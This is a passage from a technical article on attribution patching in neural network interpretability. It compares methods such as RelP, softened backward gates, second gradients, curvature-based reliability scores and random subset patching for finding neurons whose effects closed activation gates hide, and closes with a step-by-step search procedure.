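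What they add up to is the unit's output on the clean run. For the closed unit at (−6, 0.1), the output is −0.0015, so conservation gives the two branches a total of −0.0015 to share, however large the output is on the source run. Applying the same slopes to the difference between the runs gives:

| Patch | AtP, both branches | RelP, both branches | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−6, 0.1) to (3, 2) | −0.04 | −0.01 | 5.72 |
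| (3, 2) to (−6, 0.1) | −25.02 | −11.29 | −5.72 |
| (3, 0.1) to (3, 2) | 5.43 | 2.71 | 5.43 |

RelP reduces the overestimate when the unit switches off, from about 4.4 times the true change to about twice. It doesn't help when the unit switches on. In the last row only the linear branch changes, so the ordinary gradient is exact and the half rule gives half the true change.

Jantsch and colleagues, who also split the credit between the branches, use nearly the same slopes. They replace the gate's slope with its activation divided by its pre-activation, which for SiLU is again the sigmoid. They tested their method on Llama 3.1 8B by ranking attention heads and neurons, switching them all off, restoring the highest-ranked ones, and measuring how much of the right answer's probability came back.

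On factual prompts, their method scored 123.5 and attribution patching scored 81.4. On the recipient task, they scored 86.9 and 84.4, while ranking the attention heads by activation size scored 93.1. Restoring components to a model that is otherwise switched off also differs from patching one node, so these scores are weak evidence about missed gates.

Their scores had a correlation of 0.80 with activation patching results across all 1,024 attention heads on the recipient task, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was only 0.39, which they attribute to the roughly 900 heads with negligible effects, whose order is mostly noise.

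### Softening the gate in the backward pass

The rules so far do nothing for a ReLU, whose gate is exactly zero below the threshold. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, replace this hard gate with a gradual one, but only in the backward pass, so the model's predictions stay the same. They reason that small changes in an image would shift the pre-activation. If it is normally distributed around z with standard deviation τ, the gate is open with probability Φ(z/τ), which they use as the slope. They set τ to 0.6 in their tests.

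We can apply this to the suppressors from earlier, which kept a ReLU off until a patch removed them:

| Suppressor's weight | Clean z | AtP score | Score with softened gate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.91 | 2 |
| 5 | −3 | 0 | 0.000001 | 2 |

The softened gate gives a nonzero score to the suppressor that only just closes the unit. But at z = −3 the gate is five standard deviations from opening, so the score is practically zero. A sigmoid with the same temperature has a thicker tail and gives a score of 0.03.

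Raising the temperature would make distant gates easier to detect, but would also give credit to units that never open. Even at 0.6, a patch that moves z from −0.1 to −3 gets a score of −1.26, although the unit stays off and its output doesn't change. The local slope doesn't indicate whether the source value is above or below zero.

In tests on 1,000 photographs with three image models, the method improved 46 of 60 comparisons and made 7 worse. In ResNet50, it reduced infidelity, which measures the gap between the predicted and actual effects of disturbing the image, from 83.3 to 6.0. Integrated gradients scored 66.8 and DeepLIFT 73.2.

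These tests use small or moderate pixel changes, which push many units slightly across their thresholds. The softened gate is best suited to this situation. Satkiewicz and colleagues haven't tested it on language models. For GELU and SiLU, they leave the gate unchanged, which gives the same slope as RelP.

### Circuits of single neurons

Arora and colleagues were the first to apply RelP to individual MLP neurons, which they did to study singular and plural verbs in Llama 3.1 8B. They chose neurons using 300 pairs of prompts and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. They applied the usual RelP rules and also held the attention weights constant. A circuit of about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb when they set the other neurons to their average values. Setting those 200 neurons to their averages instead removed nearly all of the preference.

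They compared RelP with a version of integrated gradients that moves activations rather than inputs. This version needed ten backward passes where RelP needed one, and generally produced less faithful circuits of the same size. Its formula describes a path for a single neuron, but ten passes can't give each of Llama's roughly 459,000 neurons a separate path. The neurons were presumably moved in groups, which would mix their contributions as in EAP-IG.

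This is good evidence that RelP finds the neurons that matter for this task. If it had missed a neuron with a large effect, the circuit would probably have lost some of the preference for the right verb. But the nodes were unit outputs, so the result doesn't contradict the score of 0.007 for a pre-activation. It suggests only that gates in later layers hid little of the neurons' effect on subject-verb agreement.

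The score depends on the difference as well as the slope. Without a second prompt, Arora and colleagues compare each activation with zero, so a ReLU that is off always scores zero, as the suppressor example showed. For the GELU unit at −3, with the output as the node, the score is −0.004 × 1 = −0.004. The slope of 1 is correct, but patching in the output from the source run has an effect of 1.96.

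*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) used this zero-baseline score to find the neurons that handle agreement in Pythia-1B. Scoring with the difference between paired prompts instead gave the same top 50 neurons in the same order, and 944 of the top 1,024 were the same. Integrated gradients and RelP shared 44 of their top 50 neurons.

The zero baseline may have done so little harm because half of Yao and colleagues' prompts had singular subjects and half had plural ones. A neuron that is off for singular subjects could still get a high score from the plural prompts. With only singular prompts, the zero-baseline score would have missed it. They also compared only the tops of the rankings, so a neuron that all three methods missed would not appear in the comparison.

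## How can missed units be found without patching every one?

None of these replacement slopes recovers every hidden effect with less work than patching. A researcher can instead keep the plain attribution scores, use quick checks to find scores that may be far too low, and patch only those nodes. Some checks use values that attribution patching already computes, while others need extra gradients or extra runs of the model.

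### Which units changed between the runs

Attribution patching runs the model on the clean and source prompts, and each pass computes the pre-activation of every gate. Storing and comparing these values identifies the gates that are closed on the clean run and open on the source run, with no further passes.

The list may contain thousands of gates per layer, so it needs sorting. The attribution score of each unit's post-activation is a good sort key, because the unit's own gate doesn't distort that score.

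A high score here shows that the unit matters, but not which earlier node opened it. To find that node, we can start a second backward pass at the unit's pre-activation z instead of at the metric. The closed gate comes after z, so it can't block this gradient. In the earlier example with z = a − 3, the slope of z with respect to a is 1 and a rises by 5, which accounts for the whole change in z. We would then patch a, although its ordinary score is only −0.06. Each opened unit needs its own backward pass, or two for a SwiGLU unit (one from g and one from u), and closed gates in earlier layers can still block the gradient in these passes.

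Checking only whether gates are open would miss changes within the negative range, which can matter when u is large. Sorting all units by their post-activation scores avoids this problem.

A gate is harder to find if it is closed in both runs but would open if we patched one node. In the earlier example, neuron a raises z by 5 while another neuron lowers it by 4, so z goes from −3 to −2 and the unit's output hardly changes. To find this gate, we need the separate effect of each earlier node on z.

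The recomputation described earlier, which applies the unit's nonlinear function separately for each earlier node, would reveal such a gate. Kramár and colleagues outline a version for connections into MLP neurons but don't test it. Multiplying the weight matrices in advance leaves little arithmetic per token for each connection between two neurons. But by their formula, the stored products for Pythia-410M would need 23 times as much space as the MLP weights. The method would be more practical if limited to a few hundred closed gates where the metric has a steep slope with respect to the gate's output.

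### A second gradient on the source run

A backward pass on the source run, using the same metric, gives the slope at the other end of the interval. We multiply this slope by the same difference, s − c. The extra pass raises the total work from about four forward passes to about six.

| Patch into the clean run | Score, clean gradient | Score, source gradient | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU unit, −3 to 2 | −0.06 | 5.43 | 1.96 |
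| SwiGLU unit, (−6, 0.1) to (3, 2) | −0.04 | 25.02 | 5.72 |
| Suppressor of weight 5 removed from a ReLU unit | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| One of five neurons that together take a GELU from −3 to 2 | −0.01 | 1.09 | −0.04 |
| Neuron that would open a GELU that is off in both runs | −0.06 | −0.43 | 1.96 |

The source gradient finds the first three false negatives, but it overestimates their effects by factors of 2.5 to 4.4. It also gives a high score to the neuron in the fourth row, which has almost no effect on its own. These errors do little harm beyond a few wasted forward passes, as long as the second score is used only to choose which nodes to patch. The patch must still be applied to the clean run, because patching the source run would measure a different effect.

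The last row remains a false negative. On the source run, every other node also has its source value, so the unit is still off where the gradient is taken. With a ReLU in place of the GELU, both scores would be exactly zero. A suppressor is also missed if its exciter is absent from the source run. When e and s are both 0 there, the ReLU outputs 0 and its slope is 0, although removing s from the clean run has an effect of 2.

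### Using curvature to flag unreliable scores

Zhang and Wang look for unreliable scores without a gradient from the source run. They compare the first-order estimate with the next term of the Taylor expansion. For a node with a single value, their reliability score is

R = |½ f″(c)(s − c)²| / |f′(c)(s − c)|

A high R means the estimate is unreliable, despite the name. If R is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate.

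Computing R takes two backward passes. The first gives the gradient. The software then multiplies the gradient by the difference between the runs, and the second pass differentiates the result. This gives a Hessian-vector product, which contains the curvature along the direction of the patch, without calculating the full Hessian, the table of second derivatives for every pair of values.

The signed numerator of R also serves as a correction to the score. For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the move into equal steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at the start of each. The next table shows both versions for a GELU unit with a source value of 2.

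| Clean z | AtP score | R | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.00005 | 17 | −0.0009 | 1.99 | 1.95 |
| −3 | −0.06 | 6.5 | −0.45 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| −1.4 | −0.44 | 0.08 | −0.40 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| −0.75 | 0.002 | 770 | 1.64 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 5.8 | 2.26 | 2.14 | 2.11 |

For the unit that starts at −3, R is 6.5, which correctly flags the score as unreliable. As shown earlier, the one-step correction makes the estimate worse. In the five-step version, the steps start at −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1 and contribute −0.03, −0.14, 0.04, 0.90 and 1.20, so nearly all of the estimate comes from the two that start at or above zero.

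The unit at −1.4 passes the test even though its score has the wrong sign. GELU's curvature is close to zero there, so R is also close to zero. Zhang and Wang recommend thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3, but even a threshold of 0.1 would miss this unit.

R can also be high for a unit that hardly matters. If z moves from −3 to −2.75, R is 0.32, but the output changes by only 0.004. A flag means the linear estimate may be wrong in relative terms, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

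The results are similar for the earlier neuron that opens both branches of a SwiGLU unit. Its R is 6.4. The one-step correction changes its score from −0.04 to −0.29, while five steps give 5.47, close to the true effect of 5.72.

The method fails on an inactive ReLU. The slope and curvature are both zero, so R is 0/0. Zhang and Wang set R to infinity whenever the first-order estimate is zero, which flags every such unit and gives no way to rank them. The result is worse for an earlier node that also reaches the output by a linear route, because its estimate is no longer zero but the curvature still is. R is then 0, and the score looks perfectly reliable. Taking several steps helps only when some of them start where the ReLU is active. For a ReLU whose input goes from −3 to 2, five steps give an estimate of 1, half the true change.

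### How well the flags work in real models

The one-step correction lowered the median error for pre-activation neurons from 35.2 to 11.7 per cent in Pythia-410M, and somewhat less in Pythia-2.8B (35.4 to 15.6 per cent). For post-activations in the smaller model, the error barely changed (4.3 to 4.0 per cent). These results provide little information about units deep in the tail.

Reliability scores can find a real false negative. In GPT-2 small, the underestimated attention head that detects repeated tokens had an R of 1.32, well above the threshold. The correction raised its score from 0.174 to 0.404 and its rank from 27th to 12th. On the same kind of task in Pythia-410M, though, the one-step correction raised the error for the five most important heads from 22 to 47 per cent. Using five steps instead lowered it to 18 per cent.

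Zhang and Wang took 3,600 attention heads and MLP neurons from Pythia-410M and used R to look for those whose attribution estimates had a relative error above 50 per cent. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.70. This is the chance that a randomly chosen bad estimate has a higher R than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 0.5. With a threshold of R = 0.3, they flagged 40 per cent of the components and caught 89 per cent of the bad estimates. Only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were bad.

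These percentages imply about 1,440 flagged components, of which about 520 had bad estimates, and about 60 unflagged components with bad estimates. The bad estimates include overestimates, so we don't know how many of the 60 were false negatives. Flagging 40 per cent of the neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B would also leave about 5,700 to verify by patching.

Detection was much better among components with larger effects. When Zhang and Wang divided components into quarters by true effect size, the AUC was above 0.97 in each of the upper three quarters, in every model they tested. This is encouraging because false negatives have large effects by definition. But researchers don't know the true effects in advance, so they must search a list that also contains many components with negligible effects.

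### Why a flagged node should be patched, not corrected

On Pythia-410M, the correction took 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components, 2.8 times as long as the 0.8 seconds for plain attribution patching. Zhang and Wang describe keeping the time this low by including every component in one Hessian-vector product and then reading off each component's part.

However, each part then includes interactions with the other components. If δᵢ is the difference between runs for component i and Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative for components i and j, the two quantities are

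own correction: ½ Hᵢᵢ δᵢ²

part of the joint product: ½ Σⱼ δᵢ Hᵢⱼ δⱼ

For the five neurons that each raise a GELU's input by 1, starting from −3, each neuron's own correction is −0.016, but its part of the joint product is −0.078. In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the interaction terms of a typical attention head had a combined size 77 times that of its own curvature term. A joint calculation therefore can't be trusted to correct individual nodes, though it may still be useful as a rough flag.

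Isolating each node takes much longer. Zhang and colleagues measured about 19 seconds to apply the one-step correction separately to 256 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. In that time they could have patched between 2,100 and 4,900 neurons, depending on the task. Five-step corrections for the same 256 neurons took 169 seconds, longer than patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer. Patching a suspicious neuron is therefore quicker and more accurate than correcting it separately.

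### Patching random subsets

All the checks so far can miss a node whose effect appears only when it alone has its source value. Kramár and colleagues offer a check that doesn't depend on gradients. After verifying the highest-scoring nodes, they test the remainder in groups:

1. Put each remaining node into a subset with a small probability p. Their experiments used 0.01 or 0.03.
2. Patch the whole subset at once and record the change in the metric.
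3. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
4. For each node, take the average change for subsets that contain it and subtract the average for subsets that don't.

The difference in step 4 estimates the node's own effect, and every run contributes to the estimates for all nodes. A gate opens in these runs as it would in ordinary activation patching, so a flat region at the clean value doesn't matter.

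The same data give an upper bound on the size of the effects that attribution patching has missed. For each node outside the top K, a researcher can use Welch's t-test to check whether the results are compatible with an effect of size θ or more. The bound is the smallest θ that can be ruled out for all these nodes. The researcher can then state, for example with 99 per cent confidence, that no unverified node has an effect above that size.

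Kramár and colleagues computed such bounds for Pythia-12B after setting aside the top 1,024 nodes. In one case with a sizeable false negative, the bound approached the false negative's true size fairly early. In another, which averaged over many prompt pairs and had no large false negative, the bound kept falling as they added runs. Checking an average takes relatively little compute because each run can use a different prompt pair, whereas verifying 1,024 nodes separately on every pair would have taken far more.

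The number of runs depends on how much the subset effects vary. Suppose their standard deviation is 1 and p is 0.01. Ruling out an effect of 1 at the 99.9 per cent level then takes about 960 runs for a node with an observed difference of zero. Ruling out an effect of 0.1 takes about 96,000, almost as many as patching all 98,304 MLP neurons of Pythia-410M one at a time at a single token position. Subset sampling therefore needs far fewer runs than patching every neuron to rule out large missed effects, but not to rule out small ones.

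The method assumes that patching a set of nodes changes the metric by about the sum of their separate effects. MLP gates break this assumption. Kramár and colleagues prove that if nodes interact only in pairs, the estimate for a node is off by p times the sum of its interactions with all the others, so they keep p small.

For a gate with few inputs, the error is small. In the example where neuron a would open a GELU but another neuron keeps it closed in the source run, the two neurons rarely fall into the same subset. With p = 0.01, the expected estimate for a is 1.94, and its true effect is 1.96. Subset sampling therefore finds a, which both the gate comparison and the source gradient miss.

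Random subset sampling works less well if many nodes affect the same gate. Suppose that patching any one of 100 other nodes would stop node a from opening the unit. Only 37 per cent of random subsets contain none of the 100, so the expected estimate for node a falls to 0.72, and the bound could be too low. The t-test also needs subset effects that are not strongly skewed, but a gate that opens only for rare combinations of nodes can skew them. Kramár and colleagues suggest a bootstrap test, which resamples the data, as a more reliable but slower option.

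*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) describes a related method, COAR, that also disables random sets of components, usually by setting their parameters to zero. COAR then fits a linear regression in which each coefficient estimates one component's contribution. The regression adjusts for the other components in the same subsets, but it still treats contributions as additive.

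### Correcting many scores with a few exact measurements

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses a small number of real patches to improve the scores of neurons that nobody has patched. It relies on the observation that errors within a prompt often have the same sign. With a budget of 256 patches per layer, it works as follows:

1. Sort the neurons by the size of their attribution scores and divide them into eight equal groups.
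2. Patch eight neurons chosen at random from each group, 64 in total, and find the median error of their scores.
3. Add this median to the score of every neuron that remains unpatched.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest scores.

The comparison method used the same running time to patch the highest-scoring neurons and left all other scores unchanged. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's average error was 17 per cent lower than the comparison method's for naming the recipient, 26 per cent lower for recalling facts and 20 per cent lower for matching verbs to subjects.

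The sample needs to be random. When Zhang and colleagues instead applied the median error from the highest-scoring neurons to the rest, the average error rose in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled in two of the three Gemma tasks. So the errors a researcher sees while verifying the highest-scoring neurons are a poor guide to the errors in the rest.

The shared shift is far too small to rescue a rare neuron with a large effect and a score near zero. On Gemma, plain attribution patching had an average error of less than 2 per cent of the average effect. The median error can't be more than twice the average size of the errors, so the shift should be below 4 per cent of the average effect. A missed neuron with 100 times the average effect would still have a score close to zero. Adding the same number to every score also leaves their signed order unchanged.

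The results for the ten largest effects fit this reasoning. Patching the highest-scoring neurons already found nearly all of the top ten, so Guided-AP had almost none left to find. The lower error came from small improvements to thousands of scores. In a separate test on attention heads, Zhang and colleagues used curvature to decide which heads to patch. In one setting this lowered the average error by 11 per cent, but the share of the top ten heads found fell from 99.2 to 97.0 per cent.

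If the random sample includes a missed neuron, the neuron's measured effect replaces its score. But any particular low-scoring neuron has only a 0.45 per cent chance of being sampled. Even if a layer of 14,336 neurons contained ten large false negatives, a researcher would have to patch about 3,700 neurons at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Guided-AP also has a version that learns each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts. On factual recall, it lowered the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent in two Qwen models. But it selects heads to measure by their attribution scores, and in these tests it measured fewer than a fifth of them. A head that scores near zero on every prompt would never be measured or corrected. The correction also raised the error by 52 per cent on the recipient task in Qwen2.5-7B.

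### A procedure in order of cost

A search for missed nodes on one prompt pair could go as follows:

1. Use post-activations as the nodes, and store the pre-activations from both runs. Sort the units by score and note which high-scoring ones were closed on the clean run. This takes no extra passes.
2. Compute a second gradient on the source run and add its highest-scoring nodes to the list. This takes one backward pass.
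3. For each important unit that opened, run a backward pass from its pre-activation and add the nodes that moved it most. A few dozen units take a few dozen passes.
4. If the model uses GELU or SiLU, compute the joint reliability scores. Add flagged nodes as far as the budget allows, starting with those that differ most between the runs. With ReLU units, skip this step.
5. Patch every node on the list, at one forward pass each. If the sizes of the remaining effects matter as well as their order, patch a random sample of about 64 nodes too and apply the median shift.
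6. Patch random subsets of the remaining nodes until the bound falls below the smallest effect that would change the explanation. Expect about a thousand runs for a loose bound and many more for a tight one.
7. If the bound stays too high, patch every node in the layers that matter most. On the Gemma-2-9B timings, one layer takes one to two minutes per prompt, and all 42 layers would take between 37 and 88 minutes.
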